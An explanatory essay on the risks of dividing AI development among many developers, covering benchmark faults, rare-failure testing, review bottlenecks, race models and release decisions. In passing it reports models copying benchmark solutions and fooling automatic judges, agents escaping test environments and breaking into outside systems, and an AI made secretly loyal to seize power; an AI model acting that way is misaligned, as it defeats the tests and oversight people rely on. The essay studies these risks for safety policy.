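### Broken questions

Larger tests reduce the effect of luck on scores but don't help if the questions are faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to real software. The top score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

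An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents ran the tests and read the code for those tasks, and a researcher then judged 200 of them, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The real share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

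The faults can make scores too low or too high. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading, so a model could fail despite doing good work. Other tests barely checked the requested feature, so a model could pass with an incomplete solution. In the screening example, the first kind of fault lowers s and the second raises f.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points to a model's score. At least ten points of an 80.3% score must therefore come from broken tasks. Some of the solutions to those tasks may have been correct, but passing a broken test is weak evidence of that.

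OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro a few months earlier, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had stopped using the older benchmark partly because its tasks increasingly appeared in models' training data. The two benchmarks share a flaw because both take tasks from the history of public software projects, where programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

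A flawed benchmark can mislead a single laboratory for months, and it can mislead hundreds of developers at once in a divided field. But a larger field also has more people who might notice the flaw. Artificial Analysis, for example, noticed a problem with one benchmark before OpenAI stopped recommending it.

### What a clean record proves

Benchmarks measure common successes and failures fairly well. Dangerous failures may be rare, and a run of clean tests reveals surprisingly little about those.

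If a model fails on a proportion p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

A model that completes 300 trials without a failure could still fail once in every 100 requests. After 3,000 such trials, it could still fail once in every 1,000, or up to 1,000 times a day in a service that answers a million requests daily. To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, testers would need 3 million trials without a failure.

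Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers, adds that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. The same is true of AI, where the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. A thousand clean conversations about homework don't show how a model will respond to questions about chemical weapons, or whether one rare phrase will set off a hidden behaviour.

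Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same request safely five times and unsafely the sixth. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how much a short test misses by giving two small open-weight models 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. They first collected five answers per prompt, then 150 per prompt in a separate run.

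| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, five per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of those, prompts with a failure in 150 answers | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

The short test gave the right overall failure rate but missed hundreds of the prompts that could cause a failure. A developer who used it to decide which kinds of request needed more safety training would have overlooked them. Some of these rare failures may not be real, though, because an AI judge labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human's on only 80% of a sample. With 150 answers per prompt, the judge had many chances to mistake a safe answer for an unsafe one.

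Other papers report similar problems. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that when the open model Llama 3.1 8B is tested with one answer per prompt, the verdict differs from the majority verdict of 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an average failure rate of about 5.5% on its prompts even at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable.

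Testers can save some effort by predicting failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which apparently safe prompts were most likely to fail later. The 10% it ranked highest contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the chance of a bad answer to each test question and projects how the risk grows when users ask far more questions than anyone could test. The forecast assumes users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers.

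Dividing development increases the testing needed, because the rule of three applies to each model separately. To show that one model fails less than once in 10,000 requests, its developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure. Fine-tuning can change how often a model fails, so a hundred developers who each fine-tune their own model need 3 million such trials in total. If they all used one model, the same 3 million trials would show that it fails less than once in a million requests.

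### When changes outnumber checkers

An invented example shows how a shortage of checkers can turn a growing field from useful to harmful. Each developer makes 10 changes. Of these, 10% each bring a benefit of 1, 5% each do a harm of 4, and the rest have no effect. Checkers can examine 200 changes in total across all developers. They catch 90% of the harmful changes they examine and never reject a good one. Developers release every change the checkers don't reject, including unexamined ones.

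With 10 developers there are 100 changes, and the checkers examine them all. The 10 good changes bring a benefit of 10. Of the 5 harmful ones, an average of 0.5 gets through, causing a harm of 2, so the net value is +8. With 20 developers the net value is +16, and the checkers are at full capacity. With 50 developers, 300 of the 500 changes go out unchecked. Those 300 bring a benefit of 30 and a harm of 60, so the net value is 16 + 30 − 60 = −14.

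| Developers | Changes | Unchecked | Net value if developers release unchecked changes | Net value if they hold them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| 20 | 200 | 0 | +16 | +16 |
| 36 | 360 | 160 | 0 | +16 |
| 50 | 500 | 300 | −14 | +16 |

If developers hold back unchecked changes, the value stays at +16 however many developers join. This prevents the loss, but with 50 developers, 30 good changes go unused. More developers could still help if the checkers checked the 200 most promising changes instead of a random sample.

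The result depends on whether an average unchecked change does more harm than good. In the example, its expected benefit is 10% × 1 = 0.1 and its expected harm is 5% × 4 = 0.2. If a harmful change did 1 unit of harm instead of 4, the expected harm would be 0.05, and 50 developers would produce a net value of +34 even with most changes unchecked. Quick release therefore makes sense for changes that would do little harm if they failed, such as a new writing style, but much less for changes that could weaken a model's refusals.

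The example also gives every change equal weight, although most uploads attract almost no users. Suppose that benefit and harm depend on how much people use a change, and that the 200 checked changes account for 95% of all use. If total use grows with the number of changes, the net value with 50 developers is +35.5 instead of −14. Checking popular models first is therefore a good policy if checkers can tell early which models will become popular. It works less well for a model made for crime, which can do great harm with few users, or for a flaw in an obscure model that popular ones later inherit.

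### What happened when programmers sped up

Nobody has good figures for how many derived models receive a serious check. Software teams keep better records, and AI tools have recently led them to produce much more code. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before it is added to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output within a year. By the end of the study period, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check.

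The company let some changes through without waiting for a person to read them. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

This had no obvious bad effect. The share of merged changes that programmers later reversed did not rise, and after an AI-written pull request, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Either the AI reviewers replaced people well enough, or the hurried human reviews had been catching few problems that these measures would detect. But He and colleagues warn that the measures miss many defects, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. They also describe the company as unusually well suited to AI tools, so its results may be better than most companies would get.

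Open-source projects, where outsiders contribute many of the changes, may review changes less strictly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code submitted 67.5% of these joint pull requests, and projects approved them faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was the opposite for code that people wrote alone.

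Checking AI-written code may also take more effort per change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. At their own company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

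These studies show that output can outgrow human review even inside one company, so division is not the only cause. A single company can at least decide to slow down, hire reviewers or require a human check for risky code. Software is also easier to check than an AI model, because people can't read a model's weights the way they read code.

### How errors spread among AI agents

Experiments with teams of AI agents can directly compare separate and coordinated work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and programming. Independent agents worked without seeing one another's results, and a program simply joined their answers. In a central team, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked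 the results. In a peer team, agents debated one another's answers. A hybrid team had both a coordinator and some direct contact between agents.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Average turns per task | "Error amplification" in the working records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peer team | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central team | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
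| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figures in the last column are Kim and colleagues' estimates, based on the agents' working records, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as single agents. Independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once the researchers had accounted for other differences between the teams, the error measure in the last column no longer had a clear relationship with success.

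A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains how errors can accumulate. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each makes an error with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is never more than n times p. With four agents and a 5% error rate, it is 18.5%. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, p falls to 1.25% and the job fails only 4.9% of the time, about as often as a single agent makes an error. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents, so in this model the failure rate could at most quadruple. A factor of 17.2 must therefore measure something else.

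The experiments support checking more than they support central control. Peer teams did about as well as central ones, perhaps because agents in both could correct one another. This checking added a lot of work, since both kinds of team needed more than twice as many turns as independent agents. The results also depended heavily on the task. Even independent agents did 57% better than a single agent in financial analysis, where different agents could study different parts of a question. They did 70% worse in a planning task where each step depended on the last.

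Separate developers resemble these independent agents only when someone combines their work. If a hundred groups search for a better training method, 99 can fail without doing harm as long as everyone adopts the method that works. But if someone merges ten groups' adapters into one model, an error in any of them may damage the result.

### Do more developers bring more checkers?

Every new developer can also check other developers' work, and an outsider may try tests that the original developer never considered. In September 2024, the American entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, as the best open model in the world. Within days, Artificial Analysis tested the published weights and found that they did worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Earlier that year, the brothers who run Unsloth examined published software for running and training Google's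 Gemma models. They found eight bugs that Google's engineers had not caught before the release, and supplied fixes.

Outside checking doesn't always require a large institution. Of Broadwater and Broadwater, one is an independent researcher and the other is from a Californian secondary school. Their longer test required more than 1.7 million answers, which would have been expensive with a leading commercial model, but they used Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, small models that anyone can download. Outsiders also found the errors in DeepMind's scaling constants and showed that many medical models were no better than the general models they came from.

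If each of the 50 developers in the illustration checked four changes made by others, total checking capacity would rise from 200 to 400 changes and the net value from −14 to +22. If each checked six, capacity would cover all 500 changes and the net value would be +40.

Checking has not grown nearly as fast as modification. Hugging Face reports that its Open LLM Leaderboard, now archived, evaluated over 11,000 models from 2023 onward. Developers upload that many Qwen derivatives alone in about eight weeks, at the rate Hugging Face reported for the first seven months of 2026. Human voting covers even fewer models. LMArena (now Arena) counted just over 400 in its first two years. These tests measured only ability or popularity, so a model with weakened refusals could easily pass them.

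Part of the reason is that developers get downloads and recognition for a new model but little for showing that someone else's model is mediocre. Unless a law or a customer requires an audit, nobody has to pay for one. Volunteers tend to examine famous models and dramatic claims, so people tested Reflection 70B at once but did not test thousands of ordinary uploads. Checkers may also duplicate one another's work. If fifty people run the same benchmark, they reduce the effect of luck on the score but don't fix the benchmark's faults.

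Outside checking also depends more on access to the models than on how development is divided. If one central project published its weights, thousands of outsiders could test the same model and combine their results. A hundred groups that kept their models private would get very little outside checking. The best argument for many independent checkers therefore supports openness, for large developers as much as for small ones.

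### When a machine can do the checking

An automatic checker can keep up with any number of developers if each check takes little enough computing, and it can help without being very accurate. In the illustration with 50 developers, suppose software replaces the human checkers and examines all 500 changes but catches only 60% of the harmful ones. The 50 good changes add 50 and the harmful ones that get through subtract 40, for a net value of +10. The human checkers catch 90% of the harmful changes they examine, but they don't examine most of the changes, so the net value with them is −14.

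The software has to catch more than half of the harms to bring any net gain. Above that level, every additional developer adds value on average, and below it, every additional developer does harm. With 500 developers, a checker that catches 60% would produce +100 and one that catches 40% would produce −100. (If the software also rejects good changes, it has to catch more of the harms to make up for them.)

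Some tasks, such as the cap set problem, already have a checker well above this level, so adding developers nearly always helps there, although their failed attempts still use up resources. Checks are less reliable for ordinary programming, where the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro show how often even code with tests is misjudged, and less reliable still for a model's safety.

AI systems are making better checks cheaper. OpenAI says that agents can now inspect test questions, code and failed attempts more thoroughly than was previously affordable at scale. Its own audit also shows the agents' limits. For 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests barely checked the requested feature, but the agent review put only 4.1% of tasks in that category. Such tests let bad work pass, and a field that relied on agents alone would have underestimated how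 common they are.

AI software reviewed 84% of changes at the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied. It is hard to tell from this figure alone how many faults the software would have found, because an AI reviewer tends to miss errors that it would have made itself.

A checker's accuracy can also fall once developers work against it, even unintentionally. A developer who can run the checker without limit may keep changing a model until it passes, and some of those changes will hide a problem instead of fixing it. Harris's result, that selection can favour models that mislead their judges, applies to automatic judges whose flaws a model can exploit. If this lowered the share of harms caught from 60% to 40%, the net value of the same 50 developers using the same software would fall from +10 to −10, even as a larger share of changes passed.

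## Many independent release decisions

When a model fails a safety check, people are protected only if the developer then decides not to release it, and in a divided field each developer makes that decision alone. Suppose twenty developers each have a model that gives expert help with making viruses more dangerous. If nineteen keep their models private and one publishes, anyone can get that help, just as if all twenty had published.

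Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They assume that everyone wants what is best for the world but sometimes misjudges it. The person who overestimates the benefits most is then the one who acts. For example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, but one landowner, Thomas Austin, was enough. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

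### The most optimistic developer decides

Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and each of n developers has an independent chance p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. As with errors in a team of AI agents, the chance that at least one developer releases it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release, the chance that at least one does so is about 23% with 5 developers and 64% with 20. This can happen even if nobody is careless or selfish. The average of twenty honest judgements would probably be right, but the release depends on the most favourable one.

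The chance that at least one developer is wrong is lower when their judgements are correlated. If the twenty developers' errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, each developer is still wrong 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one is wrong falls from 64% to about 34%, the same as for eight independent developers. If all twenty relied on the same test, it would be 5%. The developers make as many mistakes in total, but they tend to make them on the same occasions, and one release does about as much damage as twenty. Similarity between developers therefore helps a little here, although it weakens them as checkers.

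The reverse problem occurs when any one party can block something good. If twenty laboratories must all agree before a safety standard takes effect, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, a good standard fails 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as a real example. A rule that lets any reviewer stop a release would prevent the curse but cause this reverse problem. A majority vote largely avoids both problems. With five independent voters who are each wrong 5% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

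Developers can also protect themselves without talking to one another by demanding stronger evidence when more of them could act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the true values of possible releases average 0 and typically vary by about 1, and developers' estimates of those values are typically off by about 1. A lone developer should release anything it estimates to be worth more than 0. Two developers should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

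*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse mostly affects people who ignore their own fallibility. But to correct for their fallibility, developers must each estimate how many others face the same choice, which is hard for someone uploading a model to a public website. This solution also fails if even one developer ignores it.

Critics object that independent action has often been good for the world. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record may not support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have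 been so deferential that some extra independence did them good. The objection is fair for most research, but it is weaker for a release that could kill many people, because a long record of modest benefits would not make up for one such mistake.

### Speed and caution in a race

Real developers also want to beat their rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race in which each team must choose between speed and caution.

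Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

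Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk d of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

(or at full safety, if this exceeds 1). More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

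The results change when teams know more. With e = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 2, two teams | μ = 2, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

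Information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity e, so a leader that knows its rival is close behind gives up most of its safety. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, can't tell whether reducing safety would help. But when μ and e are both low, public information can be safer than having each team know only its own capability.

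Later models suggest that the effect of information depends on the kind of race. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, while Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The chance that the leader wins is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 50. They found that public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. When a small lead decides little, it is safer for both sides to know where they stand.

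Their historical examples also show that both knowledge of a rival's progress and secrecy about it can speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the American satellite programme sped up. But secrecy made the missile race worse. The US Air Force believed in 1957 that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, so the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40.

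In both these models, each team chooses its level of safety once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. If the risk of disaster is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without a government forcing them to. Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. This model probably fits today's leading laboratories better, since they release several AI models a year and watch one another closely. If so, more openness about what they have built would make the race safer.

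In most of the later models, adding competitors increases the danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that dividing a fixed stock of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects winning to leave it worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a similar race. In this model, a laboratory will slow down by another month only if the delay reduces the total danger by more than a certain amount:

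N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ is how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term grows with N because each laboratory has more rivals to take the prize from. If one rule set the same speed for everyone, the amount would be just r. With Gan's numbers, the amount is 8.3% a month for three racing laboratories and 0.25% a month under a common rule.

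In Gan's calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four, but only 6% if three laboratories follow a common rule. The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so how the figures compare is more informative than their size. Gan also assumes that adding a laboratory adds no danger if everyone goes at the same speed. Without that assumption, laboratories don't always race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

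Gan finds that complete openness would end the race. If every laboratory published each advance immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed set by the common rule. This is an ideal case, because real publication is late and partial, and it also helps foreign rivals. Complete openness also conflicts with the lesson of the unilateralist's curse, because nobody has a chance to withhold an advance that is published immediately.

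Other work suggests that rivalry doesn't affect all developers in the same way. In an experiment with people, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' position in the race influenced unsafe choices more than their taste for risk did. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, showed that firms are more likely to release a system too early when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's trial.

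### Releases that nobody can take back

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT after finding that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began the withdrawal three days after the release, and users got the old version back without doing anything.

A year earlier, a Microsoft research team had published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then taken them down because it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the weights, and some uploaded them again, so the team could still run the test but could no longer withdraw the model.

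Any one party can also make a recall of published weights fail, because a recall succeeds only if everyone with a copy deletes it. If 100 people have copies and each is 95% likely to delete theirs, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Even a complete recall wouldn't remove models already derived from the original, which may have different names and no record of their origin.

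A recall can be useful even if some people keep their copies. If a medical model gives wrong doses, most users will want to replace it, and a warning that reaches 95% of them will prevent most of the harm. But if someone could use the model to plan an attack, the people who keep their copies will include those who most want to misuse it.

The release of a hosted model isn't perfectly reversible either. A thief may have copied the weights, and other developers may have trained their own models on the outputs. Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who relied on it, and some users prefer open weights because no company can take them away.

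Isolation limits the damage from a bad change for a while. If ten groups keep their models to themselves, a mistake by one affects only that group's users, and the group can still correct it. After a second group copies the change, both have to correct it, and after anyone publishes the weights, correction depends on thousands of strangers. A flaw that appears at a random time will stay in one group for six months on average if groups copy one another once a year, but for only three or four days if they copy every week, which gives testers much less time to find it.

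### One large project or several

If more competitors mean more racing and more chances of a bad release, the obvious remedy is to have fewer of them. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered the extreme version, asking whether the United States and its allies should combine their AGI efforts into one project, which alone would train new base models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

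A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. But Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because governments could regulate several projects and competition can also improve safety. Rival companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect of pooling all Western computing power on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling would avoid the losses from splitting that power, which could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. However, China might respond by centralising its own efforts, and the single Western project might have fewer new ideas and move more slowly because of bureaucracy. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they might also find it difficult to pause.

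Security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also be a more attractive target. A reader's comment on the essay gave a hypothetical example: if attackers had a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project and a 33% chance of stealing one from each of three smaller projects, they would have about a 70% chance of stealing at least one of the three.

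Hadshar and Davidson are most worried about concentrated power. With no competitors to keep up with, a single project would not need to sell its best systems widely, so the rest of the world might get much less use of them. The project would work closely with the government, and fewer outsiders would have the knowledge and motive to expose wrongdoing. A small group could secretly make the AI loyal to them and use it to seize power. Once they were powerful enough, the project's leaders might ignore any formal checks and balances, which are easier to ignore than a competitor.

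They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress that they could easily be wrong, and that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one careful project.

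The same reader objected that an important argument was missing. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous, and each additional project is another draw. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this risk doesn't require anyone to misjudge anything. If each draw has an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerous AI, five projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one, even if all five are equally careful. The reader thinks that one bad draw does more harm than a good one can prevent, because attacking people is easier than defending them.

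One of the essay's authors replied that a single good project could also save the rest, by discovering how to make advanced AI safe or by producing convincing evidence of a danger that others had dismissed. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable discoveries to their competitors. The author granted that the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

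With a single project, a dangerous system would also affect everyone who relies on advanced AI, and no rival would have a different system that might reveal the problem or help contain it. The chance of this is 5%. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one system is dangerous rises to 23%, but the chance that all five are dangerous falls to about 1 in 3 million. That last figure would be much higher in practice because the projects share data and methods.

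Whether it is better to divide development among many developers depends on whether the other systems could contain a dangerous one. They probably could if it were only a little better than they were at fraud or hacking, but probably couldn't if it designed a virus that spread before anyone noticed. In the urn argument, each model should also count as a draw, rather than each project. A project that trains five models in a row makes as many draws as five projects that train one each, though it can study each model before training the next.

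### Thousands of small modifiers

Most of this debate assumes a few projects that could each change the world. Only some of the arguments apply to a person who fine-tunes an open-weight model on legal documents.

The arguments about power and theft mostly don't apply here. Nobody has to steal weights that are free to download, and having many modifiers doesn't prevent power from concentrating if they all depend on a few companies to keep publishing base models. The argument about racing applies only weakly. Small developers may hurry to be the first to upload a compressed version of a new model, but being first rarely wins them a large or lasting prize. The other problem in Gan's model does apply, because each developer bears only a small part of the harm it may cause. For example, a modifier may never learn that its model gave bad advice to strangers.

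The unilateralist's curse applies fully to anything that many people can easily do. If 1,000 developers each independently have a 1% chance of publishing a version of a model with its refusals deliberately removed, the chance that at least one does so is above 99.99%. Developers already routinely publish "uncensored" versions of popular open models. Asking each developer to be careful can reduce the number of such versions but won't eliminate them.

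The more important decision therefore belongs to whoever publishes the base model. That company should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should publish only if it would accept the result. Few companies make this decision. If five have similar models and one is optimistic enough to publish, the caution of the other four achieves little, so the formula is a better guide to the danger with n = 5 than with n = 1,000.

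After that decision, each modification usually adds little risk, because most derived models can do nothing dangerous that the base model couldn't already be made to do. Small risks can still add up. At about 200 a day, developers upload some 73,000 Qwen derivatives a year. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 7%. (The one in a million is invented, and nobody knows the real figure.)

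The risk also varies greatly between developers. A translation model with twelve users is almost harmless, so it hardly matters that its developer can't recall it. A few small developers can do much more damage, for example by training an open-weight model on data about dangerous viruses that its original developer had left out, or by turning it into an agent that copies itself to other machines. The arguments about large projects apply almost unchanged to these few, and will apply to more small developers as open-weight models become more capable.

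## Arrangements that keep groups separate but check before spreading

A rule strict enough for those few developers would be far too strict for a translation model with twelve users. It would also slow the search, because people try fewer odd ideas when they have to ask permission first. A better arrangement would leave groups alone while they search, then check their results before many people depend on them.

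How well such an arrangement works depends on four choices: when groups share results, who checks the results, which changes can spread without a check, and how people trace and repair a fault that gets through. In FunSearch, groups share results at a reset every four hours, and an automatic evaluator checks them. AI developers have no such evaluator for most of their work, so they lose some speed or some variety with each choice.

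### Sharing at intervals

The best evidence on timing is a route-finding experiment in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018). People worked in groups of three, and each person had 17 attempts at a map of 25 cities. In the groups with intermittent contact, people saw their partners' latest routes on every third attempt.

| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Trials in which the group found it, with a saved best route |
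|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences in ability and in the maps, intermittent contact beat constant contact by more than chance would explain. Its lead over no contact could be due to chance, but people who never saw a partner's route had worse routes on average. Even the person with the best route improved most when they saw the others' routes after a break, although those routes were worse. Partners who had been working alone were more likely to have found a good stretch of route that the leader lacked.

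The last column comes from a second set of trials, in which the software displayed each person's best route so far and let them reload it with one click. People then explored less, and the advantage of intermittent contact disappeared. AI developers could have the same problem because they save every version of a model and can always go back to the best one. A group could ignore its rivals for six months and still gain little if it returned to its own top-scoring model every week. It may also need to commit to developing a weak branch for a fixed time.

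That extrapolates a long way from an experiment in which people worked together in groups of three for at most 14 minutes. Bernstein and colleagues also expect no benefit on smooth problems, or on problems so rugged that two similar solutions can differ completely in quality.

Publishing once a quarter would delay a good result by about six weeks on average, and publishing once a year would delay it by six months. Six months is a long delay in a field where open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four. Quarterly publication would probably preserve some variety without leaving everyone on outdated base models, though no experiment has tested that interval. It would also let checkers compare a whole quarter's results and start with the most promising.

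Warnings about faults shouldn't wait for the next publication date, because a report that some dataset weakens refusals gives nobody a design to copy.

### Who does the checking

A developer that checks its own model gets an answer quickly, but it tends to miss the same flaws it missed while building the model. Other developers would look in different places, but few companies want a rival to examine an unreleased model. A specialist contractor avoids both problems and spreads the cost of its expertise over several clients.

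A shared tester can also spread its mistakes across several clients. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Meta and Google are competitors with separate staff and models, but this separation protects each from the other's errors much less when both send their models to the same tester.

The two incidents involved the same contractor, which shows how a field can have many developers and very few checkers. This doesn't prove that the incidents had the same cause, or that contractors are more careless than companies' own testers, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had also escaped from a test environment. If twenty developers use one contractor, a mistake in its methods can affect all twenty. If they are split evenly among four contractors, a mistake by one affects five developers, and the other three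 contractors can notice it or take over the work. Four contractors will make more mistakes between them than one would, but each mistake will affect fewer developers. One advantage of a single contractor is that it has to correct a mistake only once.

New audit rules may keep the number of auditors small. Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the companies.

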